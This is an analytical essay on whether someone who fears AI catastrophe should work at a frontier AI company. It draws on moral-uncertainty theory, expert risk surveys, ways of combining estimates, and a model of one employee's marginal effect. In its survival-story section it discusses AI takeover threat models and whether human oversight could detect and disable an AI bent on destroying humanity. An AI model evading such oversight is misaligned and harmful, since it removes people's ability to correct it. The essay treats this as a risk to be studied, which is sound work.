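# Deciding whether to take part in AI development when catastrophe seems likely and the right moral view is uncertain

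## The decision and the two kinds of uncertainty behind it

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that would outperform people at almost all intellectual work. Many of the people building them think the work could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Someone who believes this and has the skills to work in the field has to decide whether to take part. She does not know how large the danger is, or how much one more employee would raise or lower it. Even if she knew both, she might still be unsure what to do, because thoughtful people hold moral views that imply different choices.

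People in this position have made opposite choices. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, one of the companies building AI, and gave AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent, but he stayed at the company. Hubinger's figure covers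 only extinction within ten years, so it is not the same quantity as Carlsmith's. Still, a disagreement about the size of the danger does not seem to explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed.

### Not knowing the facts, and not knowing what is right

Alice has £20. She can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She might doubt the figure of eight, because nets tear and some are never distributed. That is factual uncertainty, and better evidence would reduce it. Now suppose she knows exactly what the nets would do but still can't tell whether she must give the money away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use this second case in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to introduce their subject, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would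 remain even if one knew all the facts.

Their other opening example is structured more like the AI case. A government knows that a carbon tax would make people alive today poorer and future people better off. It does not know how to weigh one group against the other, so it does not know whether to pass the tax.

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 100 per cent. Alice might have 70 per cent credence in a demanding moral view, on which she must donate, and 30 per cent in a lenient one, on which she may buy the meal. These numbers can be rough, because the argument of MacAskill and colleagues doesn't depend on their exact values. A person can have a credence in a complete moral theory or in a single disputed claim, such as that killing is worse than letting die.

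Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral view. Some views only rank the options. Alice could then label her best, middle and worst options 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. On other views, the sizes of the gaps between options can also be compared. If the demanding view gives donating everything a score of 10, splitting the money 5 and the full meal 0, then splitting the money is halfway between the other two. But the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If CW is one correct set of scores for a view, then so is *k* × CW + *c*, for any positive *k* and any *c*. For example, multiplying Alice's scores by 10 and adding 20 gives 120, 70 and 20, which describe the same view.

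A 10 on the demanding view and a 10 on the lenient view therefore have no common unit until someone supplies one. Every method of combining moral views, whether by averaging or bargaining, has to deal with this problem.

Alice's credences in moral views matter because she has to choose before she finds out what is right. Suppose every view she takes seriously forbids one option and permits another. There is clearly a case against the forbidden option, even if the true moral view, unknown to her, favours it. MacAskill and colleagues take this as evidence that choices made in moral doubt can be better or worse by a separate standard, based on what a rational and conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer.

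They mostly assume the facts are known so that they can focus on the moral problem. Someone with a job offer from an AI company can't assume this, and has to deal with factual and moral uncertainty at once. The philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen has argued that nobody can plausibly do so. They reply that his argument needs a premise that someone unsure how risk-averse she morally ought to be has no reason to accept.

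### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AI jobs often conflate three questions: whether humanity should build superintelligent AI now, whether a particular company should exist, and whether a particular person should work there.

Carlsmith's answer to the question about humanity is no. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) safely, and that the medical and economic benefits do not at present justify the risk. The only viable reason he sees for trying is that someone else will do it anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees at least about stopping. He judges a halt "infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Those are separate claims, since a halt could be infeasible and still be what the world ought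 to do. Anyone who believes that still has to answer the other two questions. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models), takes a position between building and halting. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask for a stop.

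Whether a company should take part depends on a different comparison, between the world with that company and the world without it, with its rivals present in both. Amodei defends Anthropic on these grounds. He argues that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, and a careful company can pull the others towards better practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's best practice is still far from good enough, and that by racing it induces others to race too. Carlsmith narrowly sides with Amodei. He feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he is less sure of the answer than he would like to be.

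Carlsmith writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company now aiming at superintelligence would have permission to proceed. He says this doesn't commit him to thinking that Anthropic should shut down on its own in the actual world, "still less" that nobody worried about safety should work there.

He is right about the logic, whether or not his decision was right. Humanity could stop if it acted together, but if one company closes, its rivals carry on, and whether an engineer accepts or declines an offer, the company and its rivals both carry on. She cannot choose that nobody builds superintelligence, so a verdict on that option tells her little about the options she has. Getting from "humanity should not build this now" to "she should not work there" requires a further premise. It might be the factual claim that her refusal would make catastrophe less likely than her presence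 would, or the moral claim that helping a project which ought not to exist is wrong even when the help makes it safer. Either premise could be true, but each needs its own argument.

Someone can believe that a town should never have built a dam above its houses and still take a job inspecting it. Working on safety at an AI company may be harder to justify, because safety staff may in effect help build more powerful systems, while a dam inspector doesn't help build a second, taller dam.

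Carlsmith says that whether a company does more harm than good is "not a decisive crux" in deciding whether to work there, because he could rightly work at a harmful company if his own work did good. The question mattered a great deal to Shaya Zarkesh, who says in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he left Anthropic partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for its existence. He thinks that Anthropic sped up the AI race, and that its distrust of competitors and of China got in the way of cooperation.

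The two men's different jobs probably explain some of the contrast. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that an employee, to a first approximation, adds force in whatever direction the institution is already pushing. Zarkesh led a team that built internal research infrastructure, which supports much of what the company does. If the company does harm on balance, the person who keeps its research running most likely does too. Carlsmith went to help write the specification of how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should think and behave, and that kind of work has a better chance of pushing in a different direction from the company as a whole. He allows that a duty could still forbid the work even if its effects were good.

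A favourable view of Anthropic would not settle the decision either. Carlsmith thinks that if he leaves the company, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.

### What counts as taking part

Taking part in AI development means contributing labour or money to a company that builds frontier AI. The work is not limited to research. Capabilities research improves what models can do. It includes pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Safety researchers try to make models controllable and to find out when they are not. Policy staff work on the company's own rules and on the laws it wants governments to pass. Support staff keep the rest running through work on infrastructure, security, recruitment and finance.

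Capabilities work and safety work are harder to separate than the job titles suggest. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, describes a dispute over prosaic alignment, which uses current kinds of methods to align current kinds of models. Critics say that this research speeds companies up, because they have to align a model before they can deploy it, and that the methods are unlikely to work on superintelligence. Defenders say that its lessons may carry over to superintelligence, and that it would at least let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced to speed up alignment research.

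Halberstadt argues that the dispute should guide an independent researcher's choice of topic but should not deter anyone from taking an alignment job at a frontier company, because the company will otherwise hire someone equally able who does not care about the danger. If so, a person can doubt the value of the research and still have good reason to do it. But he gives no evidence for this claim about hiring, and much depends on it.

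Investment is the form of participation that people most easily overlook, and it can continue after they leave the job. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP interview with Coxon, reports that he left Anthropic before his shares there had fully vested but still held shares in OpenAI. He called them "blood money", said he was keeping them, and a few days later promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. Shares can also bias people who stay. Carlsmith worries that equity makes employees less inclined to press for anything that would hurt the company commercially, and notes that holding other AI stocks carries the same risk less directly.

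The choice has become pressing for staff at these companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) uses more than two dozen unnamed sources to describe arguments at both companies over whether to release their newest models and whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic told Mills that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Within a week, Amodei had announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next pretraining run. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance frontier AI to projects that include alignment. In October, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) had already urged lab staff to reassess their projects and to move at once if they had a better opportunity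 to reduce the danger.

### The engineer and four moral views

Suppose an engineer has an offer from a frontier AI company. She thinks a catastrophe is a real possibility, and she is unsure which moral view is correct. She could take a general role at the company, doing ordinary product or capabilities work, or a safety role there. Or she could take an outside role, doing safety or policy work somewhere else.

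The outside role matters because someone who declines a job usually does something else instead. The engineer should certainly consider working for an international treaty to rein in all the companies. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay complained that he had ignored this obvious alternative, which is not quite fair, since the essay does discuss campaigning for restraint from outside.

She takes four moral views seriously:

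- On the long-run view, what matters is the total good an act produces, counting everyone who will ever live.
- On the present-people view, which philosophers call person-affecting, what matters is how an act affects the people alive now.
- On the duty view, one must not help to impose a serious risk of death on people who have not agreed to it.
- On contractualism, an act must be justifiable to each person it affects.

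Settling the facts would not make these moral views agree. Suppose she knew for certain that her work in the safety role would slightly lower the chance of catastrophe. On the long-run view, that small reduction could be worth an enormous amount because so many future lives depend on it. On the duty view, she would still have to know whether taking the job meant helping to impose the remaining risk. Under contractualism, she would need a justification she could give to a particular person who bears that risk and may get little in return.

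She does not know for certain whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so she starts with her own estimate of the probability, often called p(doom).

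## Estimating the risk of catastrophe when experts disagree

People who quote a p(doom) are often answering different questions. The engineer can compare her estimate with anyone else's only if she knows which outcome each figure refers to, by what date, and under what assumptions. These assumptions include whether companies keep building more capable AI, whether governments impose a pause, and how much effort goes into safety.

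### How one panel can give both 0.08 and 10 per cent

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute defined "catastrophe" more narrowly than this report does, as AI causing more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by the end of it. The experts answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The summary's text gives the median expert's answers but not the spread around them.

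| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people could quote this panel accurately and give figures that differ by a factor of 125. The figure changes even more when the outcome is different. The median estimate was 62 per cent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

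None of these figures is an estimate of extinction or permanent loss of control. A disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to recover, and humanity could lose control of its future without mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even billions of deaths would not be extinction if some people survived, and that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative unless its time span and assumptions are stated.

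The time span of a risk estimate is easy to misreport. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent covers the next ten years, but a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which has only about four years left. Even accurately quoted estimates can seem to conflict when they cover different periods. If the risk is 10 per cent in each ten-year period that humanity reaches, the risk over fifty years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, so someone who gives 10 per cent for ten years and someone who gives 41 per cent for fifty may agree completely.

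Estimates can also lose their conditions when people repeat them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepts that figure, but thinks a slowdown is as likely as not and would cut the risk to 10 per cent, would put the overall risk at 40 per cent.

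The engineer decides to ask how likely a catastrophe is this century if companies keep building more capable AI, no government imposes a pause, and safety effort stays at about its present level.

### What researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, comes closest to asking about the relevant outcome. It asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline and doesn't mention a pause or the level of safety effort.

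The group published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they are already partly out of date. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a median estimate of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent, which is higher because some respondents gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent at least 25 per cent.

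The median had been 5 per cent in 2023, but this doubling is easy to overinterpret. Only 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or higher, so the median would have fallen below 10 if two in every hundred had answered slightly lower.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues. No one knows whether the people who replied are more worried than those who didn't.

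Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 round framed its questions. A University College London team instead asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, as Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the 10 per cent median, since a person can think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about disinformation. But it suggests that many researchers who give a number when asked don't spend much time thinking about the risk.

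Another panel, of 272 experts in late 2025, gave figures that sound far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five. "Catastrophic" here covers events such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so one very expensive cyberattack might qualify. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that experts expect safety work to reduce the risks than as an estimate of how likely a much larger catastrophe is.

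Surveys of how fast researchers want AI to develop don't provide a risk estimate, because a preference about pace depends partly on how much risk someone would accept. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the earlier AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent preferred a slower global pace, 34 per cent a faster one and 29 per cent the current one. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't establish a trend.

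### What individuals say

Most people first saw these numbers in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic over odds of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far higher.

Several of the higher figures come from people who have worked at the companies, including Hubinger, Williams and Geoffrey Irving. Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no figure, but he sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

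Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate that chance, which is a reason to treat his figure with caution. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks.

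The most prominent pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't offer a percentage. They argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Because that claim is conditional, someone could accept it and still put the overall risk at 50 per cent if she thought there was an even chance that humanity would refrain from building such a system. Soares himself calls extinction the most likely outcome.

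Sceptics don't always give numbers either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could easily make a virus that could wipe out humanity, because the parts would have to come together in the right order and at the right temperature, and a single error could ruin the whole thing. Both spoke to Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

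Xing's argument counts against one route to extinction, though Soares thinks an AI might run an automated laboratory without human help. Khlaaf's argument is harder to answer. Nobody can check an extinction forecast against a record of past extinctions, so these figures are beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The engineer still has to accept or decline the job, and either choice will reflect some view of the danger.

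### Building an estimate from four ways to survive

She could also build her own number. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways in which humanity might come through:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
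- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the four, and ¬ for "fails", the probability is

P(¬T) × P(¬C | ¬T) × P(¬A | ¬T, ¬C) × P(¬O | ¬T, ¬C, ¬A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The calculation works like a series of up to four coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives and the tossing stops. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next, and each coin may have a different bias.

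If each of the four ways of surviving has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing, the risk is about 66 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is 0.01 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues also consider unequal chances. If the four have a 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent chance of succeeding, in the order above, the risk is 21.6 per cent.

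The paper makes two minor errors. It puts the lowest risk of destruction at roughly 24 per cent for a pessimist who gives each of the four ways of surviving a 5 to 25 per cent chance, but the correct figure is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. It also claims that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their estimates of the risk of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 99.99 and 34.39 per cent, which differ by a factor of about three.

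Neither slip affects the main argument, which is that confident optimism requires high confidence in particular ways of avoiding catastrophe. The money and talent going into AI count against a technical plateau. A ban would need countries and companies to stop racing. Alignment has to overcome conflicts over resources and over human attempts to control AI. Oversight has to work nearly perfectly for a very long time, because small risks add up. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that either a technical plateau or a ban will hold. To keep the risk of destruction at or below 5 per cent, she must also be at least 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight will work if neither does.

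The engineer can't use Cappelen and colleagues' result unchanged. They look a few thousand years ahead, which raises their estimate relative to hers. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but not cases in which AI holds political power while people still run their own lives. She includes those cases if the loss of control is permanent, which pushes her estimate up. Her question also assumes no pause, which rules out a ban as a way to survive. If each of the other three ways to survive had a 50 per cent chance of failing, her estimate would be 12.5 per cent.

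The philosopher Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. For example, there might be many superhuman systems, most of them badly aligned, that keep one another in check. An estimate that overlooks such possibilities will be too high. Adding a fifth category called "everything else" doesn't help, because nobody can judge the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung would use the method to set an upper bound on the risk, and add up the chances of specific stories in which AI destroys humanity to set a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

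In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that the result is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to listing the reasons why a friend might miss a party. The list is never complete, but when a friend doesn't come, the reason is usually on it. The analogy seems weak to the extent that people know from long experience why friends miss parties, but have no experience with superhuman AI.

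Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone who starts from ignorance can easily underestimate the risk. Some oversight methods would use aligned AI to monitor other AI, so they can't work once alignment has failed. If those methods made up half of oversight's chance of success, that chance would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the overall risk would rise from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent. This is a 50 per cent increase, though Grossi gives it as 33 per cent.

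The formula still holds in his example, since it already uses the chance of each failure given the earlier ones. But the example shows how easily people put in the wrong numbers. In an extreme case, a single cause, such as AI advancing faster than anyone can respond, might make all four fail together or not at all. A 50 per cent chance of each failing would then mean a 50 per cent risk overall.

Grossi also thinks that unknown ways of surviving may make any overall figure impossible to justify. If there is one more way of surviving, with an even chance of working, the 6.25 per cent estimate falls to about 3.1 per cent. With four more such ways, it falls to 0.39 per cent. But there may also be unknown ways of dying, as Dung allows, so ignorance is not a reason to prefer the low figures.

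### Keeping, deferring or averaging

Suppose that three people the engineer respects answer exactly her question with estimates of 1, 20 and 90 per cent, so that they really do disagree. She can keep her own estimate, adopt someone else's, or average the estimates.

It makes sense for an expert to keep her own estimate when others disagree if she has evidence they lack or can see where they went wrong. The fact that the estimate is hers is a poor reason to keep it, because if the others know as much and reason as well, she is as likely as they are to be mistaken. Working out a figure before hearing theirs still has some value, because if everyone adjusts to everyone else first, no independent judgments remain to average. She can record her own estimate and act on a combined one.

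Deferring to weather forecasters works well because they have track records, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. A good record on shorter-term questions about AI would be some evidence of judgment. Skill at building AI may not carry over to predicting its effects on the world.

The remaining option is to average the estimates, and the result depends on the method. The plain average of 1, 20 and 90 per cent is 37 per cent. The alternative is to average the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three odds are 1/99, 1/4 and 9. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.283, which converts to a probability of 22 per cent.

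The plain average is appropriate when each adviser has a different picture of the world, exactly one picture is right, and the engineer thinks each is equally likely to be right. Her probability then has to be 37 per cent. A very confident optimist also can't lower the plain average much. If the lowest estimate were one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, the plain average would barely change, but the geometric method's result would fall from 22 to about 6 per cent. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric result zero, whatever the other advisers thought.

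One advantage of the geometric method is that it gives the same answer whether people average before or after they learn something new. Suppose a laboratory result doubles each adviser's odds of catastrophe. The geometric method gives 36 per cent in either order. The plain average was 37 per cent before the result, and doubling those odds gives 54 per cent, but updating each adviser's estimate first and then averaging gives 43 per cent. A defender of the plain average can reply that the engineer should also have given more weight to the advisers who had considered that result more likely. If she does, she gets 54 per cent in either order.

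So the choice of method depends on why the estimates differ. If the advisers have incompatible theories of how AI will develop, the plain average seems better. If they are reading much the same evidence and differ mainly because each judges it imperfectly, the geometric method seems better, provided that no estimate is absurdly extreme.

Both methods can go badly wrong if the engineer ignores whether her advisers' evidence is independent. Suppose three advisers each start at 5 per cent and move to 20. If they all read the same report, they share one piece of evidence, and her estimate should be 20 per cent. If each found separate evidence of equal strength, she should apply all three updates to the original odds, which raises the probability to about 85 per cent. The advisers' figures are identical in both cases, so any average of them gives 20 per cent.

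Language models agree about the risk far more closely than human experts do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These should not be counted as 241 independent expert opinions, because the models probably learned from much of the same writing, including earlier reports of what human experts had said. People who work together and read each other's essays also form their opinions from shared sources, though to a lesser degree, so the engineer should give such a group less weight than its headcount suggests.

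Asking more experts doesn't cancel a bias that all of them share because of their incentives. The direction of that bias is unclear. Employees who own stock in an AI company have a reason to play down the danger, while people who chose safety careers did so partly because they were already worried. Companies may also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since talk of immense power could help sell a product. Coxon denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt and says that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate how worried their leaders are.

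The engineer may learn more from finding out where her advisers disagree than from any formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why 22 forecasters and experts disagreed about the danger over the next century. She could use the survival stories for the same purpose. With a ban ruled out, three ways of surviving remain. If each adviser thought all three equally likely to fail, the adviser who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent would give each about a 22 per cent chance of failing. The adviser at 20 per cent would give each about a 58 per cent chance, and the adviser at 90 per cent about a 97 per cent chance. She could then ask the first adviser why they consider oversight so likely to work and the third why they consider it almost hopeless.

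She adopts 20 per cent as a rough working estimate, close to the geometric result. She also plans to repeat her reasoning with 1 and 90 per cent to see whether her decision depends on a disagreement she can't resolve. Even a perfect estimate of the overall danger would not tell her whether to take the job. Cappelen and colleagues note that the probability of doom given a safety strategy may be more relevant when choosing one. For the engineer, that means comparing the risk if she takes the job with the risk if she doesn't.

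## Working out what one person's participation changes

Most of the danger that the engineer has put at 20 per cent will be there whether or not she takes the job. If she judges the choice by its outcomes, she can ignore any risk that is the same either way and consider only her marginal effect, which is how much her taking part changes the probability of catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90 per cent likely has a marginal effect of zero if nothing she does could alter the outcome, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent could still do real good or harm from a well-placed job.

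A high p(doom) is not enough by itself to justify either working on AI safety or staying away from AI companies, though people cite it as a reason for both. The decision also depends on how much one person's participation would change the outcome. This marginal effect matters even to people who don't judge acts by outcomes alone. MacAskill (2014), writing on replaceability in career choice, argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration.

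### How one job can move the risk

The engineer's work might make AI safer directly. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024) points out that employees have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed collaborators than most outsiders do. But *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that a binding agreement could prevent an employee from sharing an alignment insight outside the company.

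The same work might also speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique, but it arguably sped up the whole field by making models much more useful. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research. The harm from this is hard to estimate, though, because slowing down can also be dangerous. 80,000 Hours notes that if the world's computing power keeps growing while other progress stalls, the eventual advance could be more sudden and give people less time to adapt.

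Her work would strengthen one company against its rivals. The rivals might respond by racing harder, or they might learn from its methods. They also compete with it for chips, engineers and investors, so their losses could partly offset its gains. If the company were unusually careful, its lead might reduce the danger.

She might gain some influence over what the company does. Carlsmith lists things that a frontier company is well placed to do, such as publishing safety research on its best models, demonstrating frightening behaviour in them, and arguing for regulation or a pause. He is wary of assuming that Anthropic would do these things at crippling cost to its business, though he thinks it has taken costly steps in the past to avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. 80,000 Hours advises treating the chance to change a company's culture as a bonus rather than a main reason to join.

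Her presence would make the company seem more legitimate, since outsiders may assume that a worried engineer would work only for a company she trusted. Carlsmith published his reservations partly to correct that impression, but an employee without a readership can't do this as easily.

Finally, she would give up whatever she could have done elsewhere. Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety talent, and that these people might be more useful spread across governments, non-profits and other companies. He decided to join anyway because he thought his particular work would go notably better there.

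### A model of the safety role

Two invented numbers can stand in for most of these channels. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the engineer declines and leaves the field. Suppose that taking the safety role removes a share *s* of this risk, so that a fraction *s* of the futures that would have ended in catastrophe end safely. Suppose it also turns a share *a* of the otherwise safe futures into catastrophes, by speeding up AI, intensifying the race or encouraging misplaced trust. The probability of catastrophe then changes by

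*a*(1 − *p*) − *sp*.

A positive result means that the role makes catastrophe more likely. Both shares already allow for whoever the company would hire in her place.

Let *a* be 2 in 10 million. The table gives the change in the probability of catastrophe, in chances per 10 million, for two values of *s*.

| Risk estimate *p* | *s* = 1 in a million | *s* = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.9 | +2.0 |
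| 5% | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| 20% | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| 90% | −8.8 | +0.1 |

With the larger *s*, two people who agree about what the job involves should reach opposite verdicts if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other at 20. At 5 per cent, the role should be expected to do more harm than good, because it is much more likely to be taken in a future that would otherwise be safe than in one it could save. The expected effect changes from harmful to beneficial when *p* rises above *a*/(*a* + *s*), which is about 17 per cent. With the smaller *s*, that threshold is about 95 per cent, so almost everyone should expect the role to do more harm than good.

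The role lowers the risk when the odds of catastrophe are greater than *a*/*s*, however small both shares are. The size of the shares affects how much the role changes the risk. The dispute about fanaticism is partly about whether chances this small should affect a decision at all.

A role that lowers the risk may still be the wrong one to take. If the engineer puts the risk at 20 per cent, then with the larger *s*, an outside role that did no harm would match the safety role by removing only 0.2 in a million of the risk, a fifth of what the safety role removes. At 90 per cent, it would have to remove 0.98 in a million. The higher the engineer's estimate, the more risk an outside role has to remove to match the safety role, because there are fewer safe futures for the safety role to damage.

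The tipping point at 17 per cent depends on *a* staying the same as *p* varies, which is questionable. If catastrophe is unlikely because superhuman AI will turn out to be easy to control, then getting it slightly sooner should do hardly any harm. A simple way to allow for this is to make the harm proportional to *p* as well. The change in probability becomes

*ap*(1 − *p*) − *sp* = *p*[*a*(1 − *p*) − *s*].

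With *a* at 2 in 10 million and *s* at 1 in a million, the bracket is negative whatever the value of *p*, so the role now lowers the risk for both the optimist and the pessimist, and there is no longer a tipping point. Multiplying by *p* makes the harm smaller, but that is not the only reason. The role still lowers the risk at every *p* above zero if *a* rises to 1 in a million, which restores the original harm at a 20 per cent risk. But with *s* at 1 in 100 million and *a* at its original value, the tipping point stays at 95 per cent.

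The better version depends on why someone's estimate is low. An optimist who expects AI to be easy to control should let the harm shrink with *p*. Another optimist might think humanity will probably survive, but only because careful people will narrowly solve a hard problem. For her, a small push in the wrong direction could matter a lot, so a fixed *a* is more realistic.

### How little anyone knows about the two shares

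Nobody has measured *s*. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low and a middle case. In the low case, 10,000 researchers have a 1 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 1 per cent, an expected reduction of 1 in 100 million per researcher. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers have a 50 per cent chance of cutting it by 5 per cent, or 1 in 100,000 per researcher. With *a* fixed at 2 in 10 million, the tipping point is 95 per cent in the low case and 2 per cent in the middle case. The engineer's three advisers disagreed about *p* over much the same range, so their agreeing on a value for *p* would not settle her decision.

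Dividing a field's achievement by its headcount also exaggerates what one more person adds. A commenter on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) observed that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk. Suppose researchers have put in 10,000 years of work and each doubling removes 5 per cent. Each of the next 10,000 years of work would then remove an average of 5 millionths of the risk. The doubling after that would take 20,000 years of work, so each year would remove only half as much.

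A high risk estimate can also go with a low *s*. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no company has a workable approach to aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that an extra researcher won't substantially improve the odds. Someone who believes this can't use the bottom left cell of the table, where 90 per cent risk makes the safety role look excellent, because her reason for expecting catastrophe is also a reason to think the job is nearly useless. A person who thinks the problem is solvable but neglected can consistently hold that both *p* and *s* are high.

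If the engineer is unsure which value of *s* in the table is right, she can give each a 50 per cent chance and average the two results. At a 20 per cent risk, the role then adds about 0.6 in 10 million to the probability of catastrophe. So an even chance that her research would achieve almost nothing is enough to reverse the verdict.

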